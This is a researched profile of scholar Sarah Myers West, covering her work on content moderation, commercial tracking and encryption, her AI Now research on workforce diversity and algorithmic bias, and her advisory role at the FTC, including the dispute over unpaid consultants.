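# Sarah Myers West: from USC Annenberg to co-executive director of the AI Now Institute

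## Doctoral research on platforms, online tracking and encryption, to 2018

Sarah Myers West is a communication scholar who studies how technology companies gain power and what governments can do about it. After completing her doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2018, she became a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute (AI Now), a New York research institute that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it. In 2021 and 2022 she advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, on AI under its chair Lina Khan. She has helped lead AI Now since 2022 and is now its co-executive director with Amba Kak. She has published as both "West" and "Myers West".

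Much of Myers West's early work was on platform governance, meaning the rules and systems that social media companies use to decide what users may post and who sees it, and the rules that governments place on those companies. In content moderation, the part that users notice, a company removes, restricts or demotes a post or an account to enforce its rules. In *Raging Against the Machine*, Myers West (2017) described how this worked at the large American platforms at the time. After a user flagged a post, a moderator, often a freelancer, decided whether to remove it. The moderator checked it quickly and without context against an internal rulebook far more detailed than the public community guidelines. US law does not compel most of this, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what users post. Companies moderate anyway, since material that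 makes people uncomfortable is bad for business.

As a doctoral student, West wrote about both content moderation and commercial surveillance, in which companies collect and analyze data about people for profit. The two often happen on the same services, where the platform that decides whether a photograph stays up also records who looked at it. Her dissertation dealt with encryption, one of the few tools an ordinary person can use against surveillance of any kind.

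### Training at USC

West worked for a media intelligence firm in Singapore before she turned to research. Her student profile at the USC Center on Public Diplomacy lists a bachelor's degree in media studies and foreign affairs from the University of Virginia and a master's in public diplomacy from USC, where she was a Foreign Language and Area Studies fellow. Tech Policy Press describes both her USC degrees as communication degrees, which is probably a simplification. She did her doctorate at USC's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism, where she was the Wallis Annenberg Graduate Research Fellow. Her official biography at the AI Now Institute also lists a Google Policy Fellowship and a cybersecurity fellowship at the think tank New America.

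During her doctorate, West was also managing editor of the Netizen Report, a digest of internet rights news from the advocacy arm of Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators. She covered NETmundial, the 2014 conference on internet governance in São Paulo, and found its outcome a disappointment for civil society. In another post she criticised Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for free access to a limited set of websites, arguing that its users constantly shared data with Facebook whether or not they had logged in.

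By the last year of her doctorate, West had published three journal articles on platforms and a piece in Slate, and had given talks on encryption and the risks digital activists run, according to USC Annenberg's news page. She and Mike Ananny, an Annenberg professor, also presented a history of risk in early internet reporting. According to the same page, she had accepted the post at AI Now.

### Cookies and data capitalism

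A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise that browser later. Logins and shopping baskets depend on cookies or something similar. But an advertising company whose material loads on thousands of sites can set and read its own cookie on all of them, and so combine a person's visits into one record of what they read and buy.

*Data Capitalism* (West, 2019) is a history of these private-sector tracking technologies. The article appeared online in 2017 and in print two years later. West uses the term for a system in which turning personal data into a commodity shifts power towards those who can collect and interpret it. Interpretation matters most, because a company with millions of records can find patterns in them, while a person can do little with their own. Giving people a copy of their data would therefore not do much to restore the balance.

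The idea is close to "surveillance capitalism", the term Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School uses for an economic order in which companies treat human experience as free raw material and sell predictions of what people will do. In *Racism and Sexism in AI Technology?*, a 2020 interview on The Radical AI Podcast, West said that her early article looked at how cookies and tracking had put the internet on the path to what Zuboff describes. The article therefore covers some of the history behind the developed system that Zuboff theorizes. West's concept also commits her to less than Zuboff's does, because someone who doubts that targeted advertising steers people as well as its sellers promise could still accept that knowledge, and with it power, has moved to the companies.

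West has been turning this research into *Tracing Code*, a book for the University of California Press on the origins of data capitalism and commercial surveillance. AI Now still listed it as forthcoming in spring 2026.

### A cultural history of encryption

According to The Radical AI Podcast, West's dissertation traced the cultural and political meanings of encryption since the 1960s. Encryption turns a message into code that only someone with the key can read. While West was working on the dissertation, governments and privacy advocates were fighting over whether the police should have access to encrypted messages. Law enforcement agencies said that suspects' communications would "go dark". Advocates answered that any access built for the police would also help criminals and hostile states. People called this the second crypto war, after a similar fight in the 1990s.

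The conference paper *Do Ciphers Have Politics?* (West, 2017) contrasts an older reading of encryption, which ties it to the state, with a newer one, which treats it as protection against mass surveillance. *Cryptographic imaginaries and the networked public* (Myers West, 2018) distinguishes three readings and defines a cryptographic imaginary as a shared idea of what encryption is, does and should do, which people express in the technology they build as well as in how they talk. She adapted the concept from the philosopher Charles Taylor's "social imaginary", the common understanding that makes a society's practices possible. Her evidence came from two years of research in archives at Stanford, the Computer History Museum, the Smithsonian and IBM Research. She sorted the material by theme and traced each theme through time.

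The oldest of the three imaginaries is the occult. Hebrew scribes used a substitution cipher, Atbash, to add a layer of meaning to sacred texts, and by the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries many people associated secret writing with magic. West's strongest example is *Steganographia*, by the German cryptographer Trithemius, first printed in 1606, which appears to teach readers how to send messages through spirits. In the 1990s, cryptographers deciphered its final volume and found that it was a disguised treatise on cryptography. West thinks suspicion of secret writing outlasted the belief in spirits. She sees it in a remark by Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, that people who have something to hide should perhaps not be doing it, and in American surveillance systems that treat the use of Tor, a browser that conceals its user's location, as a reason for closer scrutiny.

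In the second imaginary, encryption belongs to the state, and West distinguishes two purposes. For national security, governments protect their own messages and break those of their enemies, in a zero-sum contest. They also use encryption to keep secrets from their own citizens, which can backfire. Britain destroyed the records of Colossus, its wartime codebreaking computer, and for years the American ENIAC, which came three years later, was thought to be the first computer. Views within a state also differ. The US National Security Agency tried to limit strong encryption, in one case by compromising the random number generator in an American standard, while some former national security officials came to see strong encryption as part of the country's security.

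The third imaginary ties encryption to democratic values. West starts with the pseudonymous pamphlets of the American Revolution and goes on to Chinese internet users who wrote "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonious", the official slogan under which the authorities censored them. She also cites Edward Snowden, who used encrypted tools to hide his messages to journalists long enough to reach Hong Kong. After his disclosures, the United Nations special rapporteur David Kaye argued that encryption creates the zone of privacy that free expression needs. West also repeats the story that coded quilts guided people escaping slavery along the Underground Railroad, which is her weakest example because many historians regard it as a legend with no good evidence from the period.

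West's central claim is that the dispute over encryption is really about "who has access to information and at what scale". She argues that officials, spies and activists talk past each other because each group starts from a different imaginary. This explains well why the argument never seems to end, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole dispute, part of which is technical. Whether engineers can give the police access to encrypted data without weakening everyone's security has an answer that does not depend on culture. West reports the advocates' position on this question but treats it mostly as one side's reading.

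She acknowledges the limits of her research. She left out copyright and the encryption that protects films and music, and governments and companies still classify some of the records. The archives mainly contain the voices of men with advanced technical education, although women and people of colour also did cryptologic work during the Second World War.

A related essay, *Survival of the Cryptic* (West, 2017), examines one community from this history, the cypherpunks, technologists of the 1990s who hoped that encryption would protect individuals from governments and companies. West read their mailing list for January 1993, when a judge had just stopped the outgoing Bush administration from wiping its emails. Members debated whether officials had a right to private correspondence. Timothy May, a co-founder of the group, disliked seeing one party demand the other's papers. Others, such as Eric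 Fogleman, replied that people with the power to use force against citizens must be able to justify what they do. That August, May described BlackNet, an anonymous market for secrets in which protecting a secret was entirely the holder's responsibility. West called this "survival of the cryptic", meaning that only the technically skilled keep their secrets.

She then compared May's idea with the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, whose emails WikiLeaks published. The hack superficially resembled BlackNet, but the hackers seem to have had links to a state, and West judged that the leaks served geopolitical power and left the public with a less clear picture than before. She concluded that whether transparency helps democracy depends on who is making things transparent and for whom. The same problem recurs in her work on platforms.

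She reused the title *Survival of the cryptic* for a journal article (West, 2022) that drew on three years of observation and interviews at conferences for people who build privacy tools. She argued that a determinist view of encryption, roughly the belief that a good enough tool produces privacy by itself, had kept the tools from spreading. In her view, advocates had paid too little attention to how race and gender affect who comes under surveillance and whom the designers had in mind. The article partly addresses the gap she had acknowledged in the archives. A keynote speaker for Signal, the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app, also named her among the scholars whose work informed a talk on the crypto wars.

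### Which users get their posts back

While researching encryption, West also studied what users can do when a platform removes their posts. *Raging Against the Machine* is a case study of the campaign against Facebook's ban on images of female nipples. She chose this campaign because it was the longest-running collective campaign against a social media platform. She collected the campaigners' posts and petitions, Facebook's public statements and press coverage, and looked for points when the policy changed.

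In 2007 Kelli Roman started a protest group on Facebook after the site deleted her breastfeeding photograph. On 27 December 2008 more than 11,000 users changed their profile pictures to an image of a nursing mother, and over 82,000 signed a petition. Facebook refused to change the rule. A petition on behalf of breast cancer survivors drew 21,000 signatures in 2013, and Facebook replied that most mastectomy photographs already complied with its policy. Around the same time the film-maker Lina Esco's #FreeTheNipple campaign brought in celebrities. An allied campaign against gender-based violence on social media led 15 advertisers to say they would leave. In June 2014 a writer noticed that Facebook had quietly made exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars. But Facebook kept the rule that all the groups objected to, which treated men's and women's chests differently.

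Famous individuals had more luck. Instagram, which Facebook owns, briefly disabled the singer Rihanna's account over topless pictures, then restored it with an apology and blamed an automated system. Heather Bays, a maternity photographer, lost her account over a breastfeeding picture and got it back only after she drew attention to the case on other social media. Myers West explained the difference using the information scholar Karine Barzilai-Nahon's theory of "network gatekeeping", in which a user matters more to a gatekeeper if she has political power, can produce and spread information, has a relationship with the gatekeeper, or could go elsewhere. In this case, Myers West argued, all four amounted to visibility. Users who could already command attention were the most likely to get redress, while those without an audience, who had the most to gain from the platform, depended on joining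 a campaign.

West chose a famous campaign because it had left plenty of documents behind. She says that she excluded smaller campaigns and that her result does not generalise broadly. The study therefore cannot show how often obscure campaigns fail or whether some succeed without publicity. Its comparison between users draws on only a handful of people, and Instagram's explanation for Rihanna's case, a technical fault, might have been true. West also concedes that nobody can tell which tactic, if any, produced the 2014 change.

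### What moderated users understand

For *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (2018), West surveyed 519 users who had been through content moderation. ("Shadowbanning" is hiding a user's posts without telling them.) She asked how they thought the system worked, how the experience affected their feelings about the platform and what they did to seek redress. Many had developed folk theories, their own informal explanations of why the platform had acted. She found effects well beyond the loss of free expression, which had dominated the debate until then, and proposed that moderation should educate users instead of punishing them. The practical argument for this is that many people learn that a platform has guidelines only when they break one. Education suits users who make honest mistakes better than spammers or harassers, who may already know the rules.

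For the other study of users, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (2019), Myers West and three co-authors read 380 reports that users had sent to Onlinecensorship.org between November 2015 and August 2017. Members of two advocacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Visualizing Impact, had launched the website to collect reports of removals and suspensions, mostly on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The lead author, Nicolas Suzor, and Andrew Quodling worked at Queensland University of Technology, and Jillian York worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

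In 108 of the reports, or 28 per cent, the user was unsure what content had triggered the action. Half of the users, 190, were confident that they understood what the platform had done, though they were not necessarily right. The researchers thought 214 users were offering their own rationalisations of the company's motives. Ninety-six suspected political bias. Supporters of Trump and of Bernie Sanders, vegans and opponents of vaccination all thought Facebook or Twitter was against them. One Australian lost a whole Facebook page over a single "malicious or misleading" post, never found out which post it was, and concluded that the censorship was political.

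These users selected themselves, and as Suzor and colleagues point out, they were a tiny fraction of the people whom platforms moderate and were probably angrier than most. Such a sample can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, so 28 per cent is not an estimate for moderated users in general. One good report is enough to establish, for example, that a company told someone a post broke the rules without saying which post, a fault that a link in the notice would fix. The bias may run in both directions, because people who accept a removal have little reason to write to a website about censorship, while people whose posts a platform has hidden without notice may not know there is anything to report.

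The samples of 519 and 380 should not be added together, because they may well overlap. West was an author of both studies, which came out within about a year of each other, and two of the second study's four authors had belonged to the team that built Onlinecensorship.org, an obvious place to find moderated users. It is safer to treat the studies as two looks at a similar group than as independent confirmation.

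On 7 May 2018, before the article was in print, a group of civil society organisations and academics, including the four authors, issued the Santa Clara Principles on transparency and accountability in content moderation, which drew in part on the study's preliminary findings. The principles call on platforms to tell each user what content was at issue, which rule it broke, how it was detected and by whom. Each item addresses a confusion found in the reports. The principles also call on platforms to publish regular figures on how many posts and accounts people flag, and what share the platforms remove or suspend.

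Suzor and colleagues regarded such totals as only a starting point. A company can publish the number of posts it removed without enabling anyone to judge whether the decisions were good, and they warned that transparency reports can become theatre to ward off regulation. They wanted platforms to give independent researchers detailed data on individual decisions, and to say more about who the moderators are and how they are trained. They were unsure how far platforms should go in disclosing who had made complaints. When the internet company Cloudflare passed on the names of people who had complained about the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer, those people became targets of harassment campaigns.

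In April 2018 YouTube published its first detailed figures on removals under its own rules, and Facebook released a lightly redacted version of its moderators' guidelines. Both disclosures came before the Santa Clara Principles and so cannot be credited to them. But after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Facebook restricted the interface through which outside scholars collected data.

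## Postdoctoral research at the AI Now Institute, 2018 to 2021

West joined the AI Now Institute in 2018. Kate Crawford, who also worked at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who also worked at Google, had launched it at New York University in November 2017, following a symposium that the Obama White House organised in 2016. They thought people were treating AI in schools, hospitals and courts as a purely technical problem, and wanted sociologists, lawyers and historians to study it as well. In 2018 the institute described itself as the first university research centre to focus on the social significance of AI.

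*AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), published that December, lists West as one of its ten authors. She had probably joined the institute some months earlier, because the study she published in April 2019 had taken a year. By September 2019 she was also an affiliate researcher at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, according to Disrupting Disruptions, a McGill University speaker series that had invited her to talk.

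West told The Radical AI Podcast in 2020 that information and power linked her work on AI to her dissertation on encryption, though the two subjects look very different. In both, she saw attempts to control information, which in the case of AI could help people make sense of the world. The parallel is loose, since encryption can give a private person an advantage over a government, while the data behind an AI system usually belongs to an institution. Her early work on cookies, which she named as a second link, is closer to her work on AI.

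### Who worked in AI

In *Discriminating Systems* (2019), West, Whittaker and Crawford argued that the shortage of women and people of colour in AI and the biases of AI systems were two versions of one problem. AI Now released the report on 16 April 2019, according to the news site Colorlines. It reviewed existing research and was meant as the first stage of a longer project. West said at McGill that she had expected to find gaps in the literature but found decades of work. The team read more than 150 peer-reviewed studies. West also collected press articles and blog posts by tech workers because she thought academic publishing had left out many of the people she wanted to hear from.

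The figures came from other organisations. Women were 18 per cent of authors at 21 leading AI conferences, according to the research firm Element AI, and about 80 per cent of AI professors were men, according to the 2018 AI Index. Company websites showed that women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. The only figures for race covered whole companies, so they are not comparable with those for women in AI research. Black employees made up 2.5 per cent of Google's full-time workforce and 4 per cent each of Facebook's and Microsoft's. All these figures date from 2019 or earlier, so they don't show who works in AI in 2026.

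West and her co-authors distrusted much of the data they had. They rejected a higher World Economic Forum estimate, that women made up 22 per cent of the field, because it relied on LinkedIn profiles and on gender guessed from first names. Nobody had published figures on trans workers. Companies also chose what to count. When Google reported that it paid men and women equally, its analysis left out 11 per cent of employees, including everyone above the rank of vice president, and men held most of those jobs.

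### The case against the pipeline

West and colleagues disputed technology companies' frequent claim that the "pipeline" was to blame because too few women and people of colour study computing and apply for jobs. In 2016 Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that fair representation would depend on what people could learn in public schools, yet 91 large Silicon Valley companies hired higher percentages of black, Latino and multiracial employees than Facebook did that year. Almost half the women who enter technology eventually leave it, more than double the percentage of men, and a better supply of graduates would not stop them leaving. Employers also hired women and people of colour into jobs below their skill level, a practice known as underleveling.

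The supply can change quickly when an institution changes its rules. Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI, stopped requiring computer science applicants to have programming experience and looked for leadership experience instead. Far more women enrolled, and the students' grades and test scores were no worse.

West and her co-authors also criticised the research behind the pipeline explanation. Many of the studies surveyed a few students at a single university, and they usually treated women as one group, in practice mostly white women. They also tended to look for the cause in women's confidence or preparation, which suited companies that would rather not examine their own workplaces. Even so, companies spent little on the pipeline. Of about $500 million that 32 technology companies gave to charity in 2017, $335,000 went to programmes for women and girls of colour.

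This is a strong case against using the pipeline as an excuse, but a weaker one against the pipeline being a cause. Women were 18 per cent of American computer science majors in 2015, not far above their 15 per cent share of Facebook's AI researchers. On those figures, much of the gap had opened before anyone applied for a job. The comparison with the 91 companies also has a weakness, because a company with many sales or support staff could do better than Facebook without finding any more engineers. The evidence on pay, promotion and departures is more damaging, because it concerns people the companies had already judged good enough to hire.

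Eight of the twelve recommendations deal with workplaces. West and her co-authors wanted companies to publish pay by race and gender, including bonuses and shares, and to report how many harassment and discrimination claims they received and what they did about them. They also wanted recruiters to look beyond elite universities, and executives' rewards to depend partly on hiring and keeping people from under-represented groups. The other four concern the systems themselves. Companies and agencies should disclose where they use AI, test it before and after release, bring in researchers from outside computer science, and consider whether some systems should exist.

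They put more hope in employees than in corporate diversity programmes. In November 2018 some 20,000 Google workers had walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and Google then stopped forcing full-time staff to take such claims to private arbitration. Whittaker was one of the organisers, as a footnote discloses. The funder, Pivotal Ventures, belonged to Melinda Gates, whom the text quotes on harassment in the industry. These connections do not affect the statistics, which came from elsewhere, but Whittaker's role in the walkout is relevant to the favourable verdict on worker protest, which she helped write.

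### How a workplace gets into a system

*Discriminating Systems* argues that biased workplaces and biased products reinforce each other. Its clearest example is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which the company trained on its past hiring to rank new applicants. The tool learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and any CV that contained the word "women's". Engineers changed it to treat those terms as neutral, but they could not be sure that it would not disadvantage women in other ways, and Amazon gave up on it.

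A dataset can also reflect the biases of the period its data comes from. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection for training and testing facial recognition, took its pictures from the news of the early 2000s, when white men dominated coverage of the powerful and famous. Only 7 per cent of the images showed black people.

Both examples show how past inequality gets into a system through its data, but not that a more diverse team of engineers would have avoided the problem. The same data would have produced much the same hiring tool whoever trained it. West herself cautioned her McGill audience that her neat account described a messy phenomenon and that the cycle was not a one-to-one relationship. On The Radical AI Podcast the following year, she said the link between who builds a system and how it behaves still needed much deeper research.

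### When a repair makes things worse

*Discriminating Systems* also discusses what happens when engineers remove a bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Researchers blamed training data dominated by lighter-skinned men. According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, the fairness community responded to such audits by building larger and more diverse datasets.

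West and her co-authors asked who would use the improved technology. Their argument has three premises:

- Police use facial recognition for surveillance.
- That surveillance does disproportionate harm to poor people and communities of colour.
- A system that recognises a group's faces more reliably is a better tool for watching that group.

If all three hold, correcting the bias can increase the harm to the people it was supposed to help. West made the same argument on the podcast, adding that a fairer error rate is little use to communities of colour if the authorities then use the system to find people to deport.

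The argument does not apply to every biased system. *Discriminating Systems* cites a widely used medical algorithm that was far more likely to enrol white patients in programmes of extra care than black patients who were just as ill. Correcting it would get black patients care they had missed. The argument therefore depends on what a system does to the people it selects, and is strongest where the selection itself harms them.

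Attempts to fix a technology's failures can also do harm. Uber used facial recognition to check drivers' identities, and it locked out some trans drivers whose faces had changed. Meanwhile, to train software that would recognise such faces better, researchers had collected trans people's YouTube videos about their transitions without asking them. West and colleagues suggested that Uber could instead offer drivers another way to verify their accounts. This would fix the drivers' problem without collecting more faces, and it is probably the most practical idea in this part of the report.

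Researchers who work on reducing bias reasonably reply that errors hurt people too. Someone the software mistakes for a suspect may be arrested, and a more accurate system makes that less likely. *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022) treats both being seen and being mis-seen as harms, and discusses a possible right against being mis-seen. Xiang also accepts that reducing bias may conflict with privacy protections, because it can require large and diverse collections of candid photographs.

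West and her co-authors had already conceded part of this. They wrote that better performance might be a necessary step towards more inclusive systems, and they asked for independent audits and more studies of bias in individual systems. They opposed treating accuracy as the whole problem. Measuring an error does not commit anyone to repairing the system, and a city that learns its software misidentifies black residents could stop using it.

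That answer works less well when the police will use facial recognition despite critics' objections. Better software would then subject people under surveillance to fewer false matches but more correct ones. Which is worse depends on what the police do with a match, and *Discriminating Systems* offers no way to weigh the two. It opposes building some other products, such as software that claims to detect sexual orientation from a face, regardless of how accurate they are or how diverse their training data is.

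West also contributed to the institute's next annual report, as did Amba Kak, now her co-director. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) covered companies' use of AI to control workers, AI's effects on the climate, and the spread of facial recognition and of "affect recognition", technology said to read emotions from faces. It also described growing movements to halt risky uses of AI. Because it was a group publication, it is better evidence of the institute's position than of West's own, though she had told her McGill audience that she was studying systems that infer personality or mood from a person's appearance.

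### A feminist critique of fairness

West developed the argument about repair in her own article, *Redistribution and Rekognition* (West, 2020), which the AI Now Institute dates to 7 November 2020. The title seems to combine the name of Amazon's facial recognition product with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between injustice in how a society distributes resources and injustice in how it regards different groups. The article begins with classification. AI researchers like precise, fixed categories, but people's lives do not fit them neatly, and whoever draws the categories has power over the people in them. The categories also hide the work of the people who help train the systems, and hide that the effects fall more heavily on some communities than on others.

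*Discriminating Systems* had included an example that connects this to West's earlier work on tracking. Facebook once increased the gender options on its profiles from two to 58, but reduced them to male, female and other in its database. The company decided how advertisers would see its users, even though users could choose how they appeared to their friends.

The article mainly criticizes the statistical approach to fairness, in which researchers aim for parity between groups, often with ready-made software toolkits. One version of parity is an equal error rate. Suppose that facial recognition wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, whatever their race. If the police run it on 10,000 black residents and 1,000 white residents, they can expect ten false matches among the black residents and one among the white. The error rates are equal, but black residents suffer ten times as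 many mistakes because the police chose to scan ten times as many of them. West argues that statistical methods alone cannot deal with this kind of inequality.

Other scholars were making similar arguments. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) compared critiques of fairness methods from philosophy, law, anthropology, feminist studies and several other fields. Some computer scientists have since reached a similar view. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best vaguely connected to what happens to people, and that researchers need to study the organisations that use it.

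West goes further and traces the field's narrow methods to the small, privileged and mostly male group that developed them. *Gender Shades* complicates this argument. Two black women carried out the study, which fits her view that it matters who does the research. But they compared error rates, the kind of statistical method she thinks is too narrow. A more diverse field might ask different questions and still use the same methods to answer many of them.

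By 2020 West doubted that technology companies would correct these problems if left to police themselves. Speaking for herself on the podcast, she said that pressure would have to come from outside, through regulation or through protest and organising. She wanted the communities that a system would affect to have a say much earlier, and to be paid for their time and travel. She saw her own role as supplying the evidence, because she thought advocacy was strongest when it rested on rigorous research.

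## Adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, 2021 to 2022

West said in 2020 that pressure on technology companies would have to come from outside, and the next year she joined the FTC, which could apply such pressure. The agency can act without a special AI law because its main statute, as Jung (2025) sets out in *FTC Authority Over AI*, prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and makes no exception for AI.

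### What the FTC can do about AI

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This rule applies to AI as it does to any other product, so a company that sells a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer breaks the law if the chatbot cannot do the job. The law also bans unfair practices, even when the company has not lied. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In 2023 the agency used this test against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

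The FTC can also challenge mergers and sue companies that use unfair means to shut out rivals, work it shares with the Justice Department. It can write rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. It can also order companies to hand over information for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. Jung cites as an example a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

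The agency, however, usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the main statute it enforces, and in April 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds for consumers. The other terms of a settlement, such as an order to delete data, therefore matter a great deal.

The FTC has up to five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, who vote on whether to sue, settle or issue a rule. Staff investigate and make recommendations. The chair appoints and supervises most of the staff but has only one vote on policy. Advisers have no vote, so West could influence these decisions only by persuading others.

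### West's title and dates

On 19 November 2021 the FTC announced five appointments to its Office of Policy Planning, which helps the commission develop long-term policy. West, Whittaker, Kak and Olivier Sylvain, a law professor, would join the agency's technologists in an "informal AI Strategy Group" and advise colleagues on new technology. The fifth appointee, the economist John Kwoka, would work on merger policy. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign that the agency would pay more attention to technologies such as facial recognition.

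The release on the FTC's website gives West's title as "a Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence", but it was probably just "Advisor" at first. CDIA, the consumer data industry's trade association, posted the text on the day of the announcement without "Senior" in West's title, and Dodd Frank Update's *FTC makes five new appointments* (2021) also gave her title without "Senior" six days later. Both called Kak a senior adviser. The FTC may have promoted West later or corrected a mistake. ExecutiveGov (2021) described all three AI Now researchers as the chair's senior advisers, but of the three, only Whittaker's title ended "to the Chair".

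West probably left the FTC between August and December 2022. Fox News reported in *Biden admin agency quietly leaned on Soros and other billionaire-backed groups* that the agency revised her job description that August, which suggests she was still there. Kak completed her own term in 2022, the year she and West began to lead AI Now, according to her staff biography, the AI Now Institute's *Amba Kak*. By April 2023, press coverage reproduced in the institute's *Former FTC advisors urge swift action to counteract AI hype* described both as "former advisers". Some later accounts confuse the order of events. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists West and Kak as co-executive directors of AI Now when the FTC appointed them, but they took up those posts later.

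### An algorithm built on children's data

In March 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, who used it to record their weight, meals and exercise. US law requires a company to notify parents and get their consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. The government alleged that the app's sign-up process in effect showed children how to avoid this step by claiming to be older. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to ones that made them under 13, and the app let them keep using it.

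The companies agreed to pay a $1.5 million fine, which the children's privacy law, unlike the FTC's main statute, allows for a first violation. They also had to delete the data they had collected unlawfully and destroy any algorithms derived from it. If a company has already trained a model on unlawful data, it keeps most of the benefit when it deletes only the data. Deleting the model removes that benefit, and can cost the company far more than the fine if the model also learned from lawfully collected data.

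This remedy fits West's idea of data capitalism, in which power comes from interpreting data as well as holding it. But the FTC had already ordered algorithms deleted in the Cambridge Analytica case in 2019 and in a settlement with the photo app Everalbum in January 2021. The government filed its complaint against WW about three months after West's appointment, so the investigation had very likely begun before she arrived. The commission had two members from each party at the time, so it could not have approved the case without Republican support.

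### A warning to Congress about automated moderation

The second step was a report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, which the commission voted 4 to 1 to send to Congress in June 2022. Congress had asked how AI could help find and remove harmful material online, including scams, fake reviews and child sexual abuse images. The FTC warned that automated tools make mistakes and can discriminate, and that because they need data, relying on them could give companies another reason to collect it. It urged great caution about requiring platforms to use such tools or depending on them too much. The report was advice to legislators and placed no duty on any company.

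West had studied content moderation for years and may well have worked on this report. According to Fox News, the FTC credited advisers from AI Now in a 2022 report to Congress, presumably this one. Fox did not say which advisers or what they had contributed. The evidence linking her to this report is stronger than any linking her to the WW settlement, but it does not show that the report's conclusions were hers.

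### The first stage of a privacy rule

In August 2022 the commission published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security. In the notice, it asked the public 95 questions, including whether consent protects people in practice, how companies treat children's data and what to do about discrimination by algorithms.

An advance notice does not change anyone's legal duties. After reading the comments, the FTC would have had to publish a proposed rule, show that the practices it covered were widespread, offer hearings and then vote on a final version, which companies could challenge in court. A final rule would have let the agency seek fines the first time a company broke it. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 along party lines to issue the notice, and the Republicans objected that Congress should make decisions of this size.

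West's research on cookies is also about commercial surveillance, but that is not evidence that she drafted the notice. Privacy advocates already used the term widely, and Sylvain, who joined the agency with her, was an expert on data protection law.

### Investigation as a kind of research

West described the job in *Women in AI*, a 2024 interview with TechCrunch, and likened investigation to research. The comparison makes sense for someone who had spent years reading archives, company statements and users' complaints. Investigators also collect documents, question people and test explanations against the evidence.

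FTC investigators can get much better evidence than outside researchers. For *Discriminating Systems*, West and her co-authors had to rely on the figures companies chose to publish, while the FTC can compel a company to hand over its records. In the FTC's reply to questions from senators, Khan wrote that outside experts might summarise technical research for a case or directly question engineers at the companies under investigation. But investigators are more constrained in other ways, because a harmful practice may not break any law the agency enforces. West still saw plenty of scope in those laws after she left. In July 2023, in a remark the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage, she said that the more straightforward path to rules for AI was to start with existing law.

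### The dispute over outside advisers

The FTC wanted technologists involved in its cases from the start. Erie Meyer, its chief technologist when West arrived, told Digiday that a company could comply with an order on paper without changing what it did. Khan later told the senators that the agency had lacked AI expertise and had approached people known for it. The agency did not advertise the positions.

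Many of these people worked without pay. In August 2022 the FTC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published an audit of the arrangement. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022), the audit found nine unpaid experts or consultants and traced the practice to late in the first Trump administration, though Khan had expanded it. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) says the agency had no comprehensive system of controls over the programme and no uniform or transparent way of choosing people. The inspector general recommended written limits on what each person could do, and has since closed that recommendation.

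West was probably one of the unpaid advisers, because the duties Fox News quoted from her revised job description match almost word for word those Khan listed for the unpaid group. If West was in that group, she reported to the chief technologist and other managers, since Khan said she herself directly supervised only two of the consultants, Kwoka and Spencer Waller.

Eight Republican senators, including Mike Lee and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Khan on 18 August. In the letter, published by Senator Lee's office (2022), they pointed out that federal regulations bar outside consultants from making final policy decisions or doing the work of regular employees. Yet the FTC had put them in its policy office. The inspector general had written that some of the consultants' job descriptions came close to a policy function reserved for federal employees. The senators counted 14 unpaid consultants or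 experts in that office. Khan replied that five of the 14 were not unpaid consultants or experts, including three people on loan from other agencies.

Khan's main defence was that the consultants gave advice while the commissioners set policy. Each had disclosed their finances, received ethics training and signed a nondisclosure agreement, and each reported to a federal manager. They could see confidential information when their work required it, under the same rules as other staff. Khan also relied on job descriptions stating that the consultants would not determine policy. But the FTC had amended those descriptions, West's in the month of the audit. The amended descriptions show what the agency permitted from then on, but they are weaker evidence of what the advisers had done in the previous nine months.

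House Republicans opened their own inquiry in October, as the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022) announced. Khan defended the practice to them in December but did not hand over all the documents they wanted, according to Murphy's *Khan defends use of unpaid consultants* (2022).

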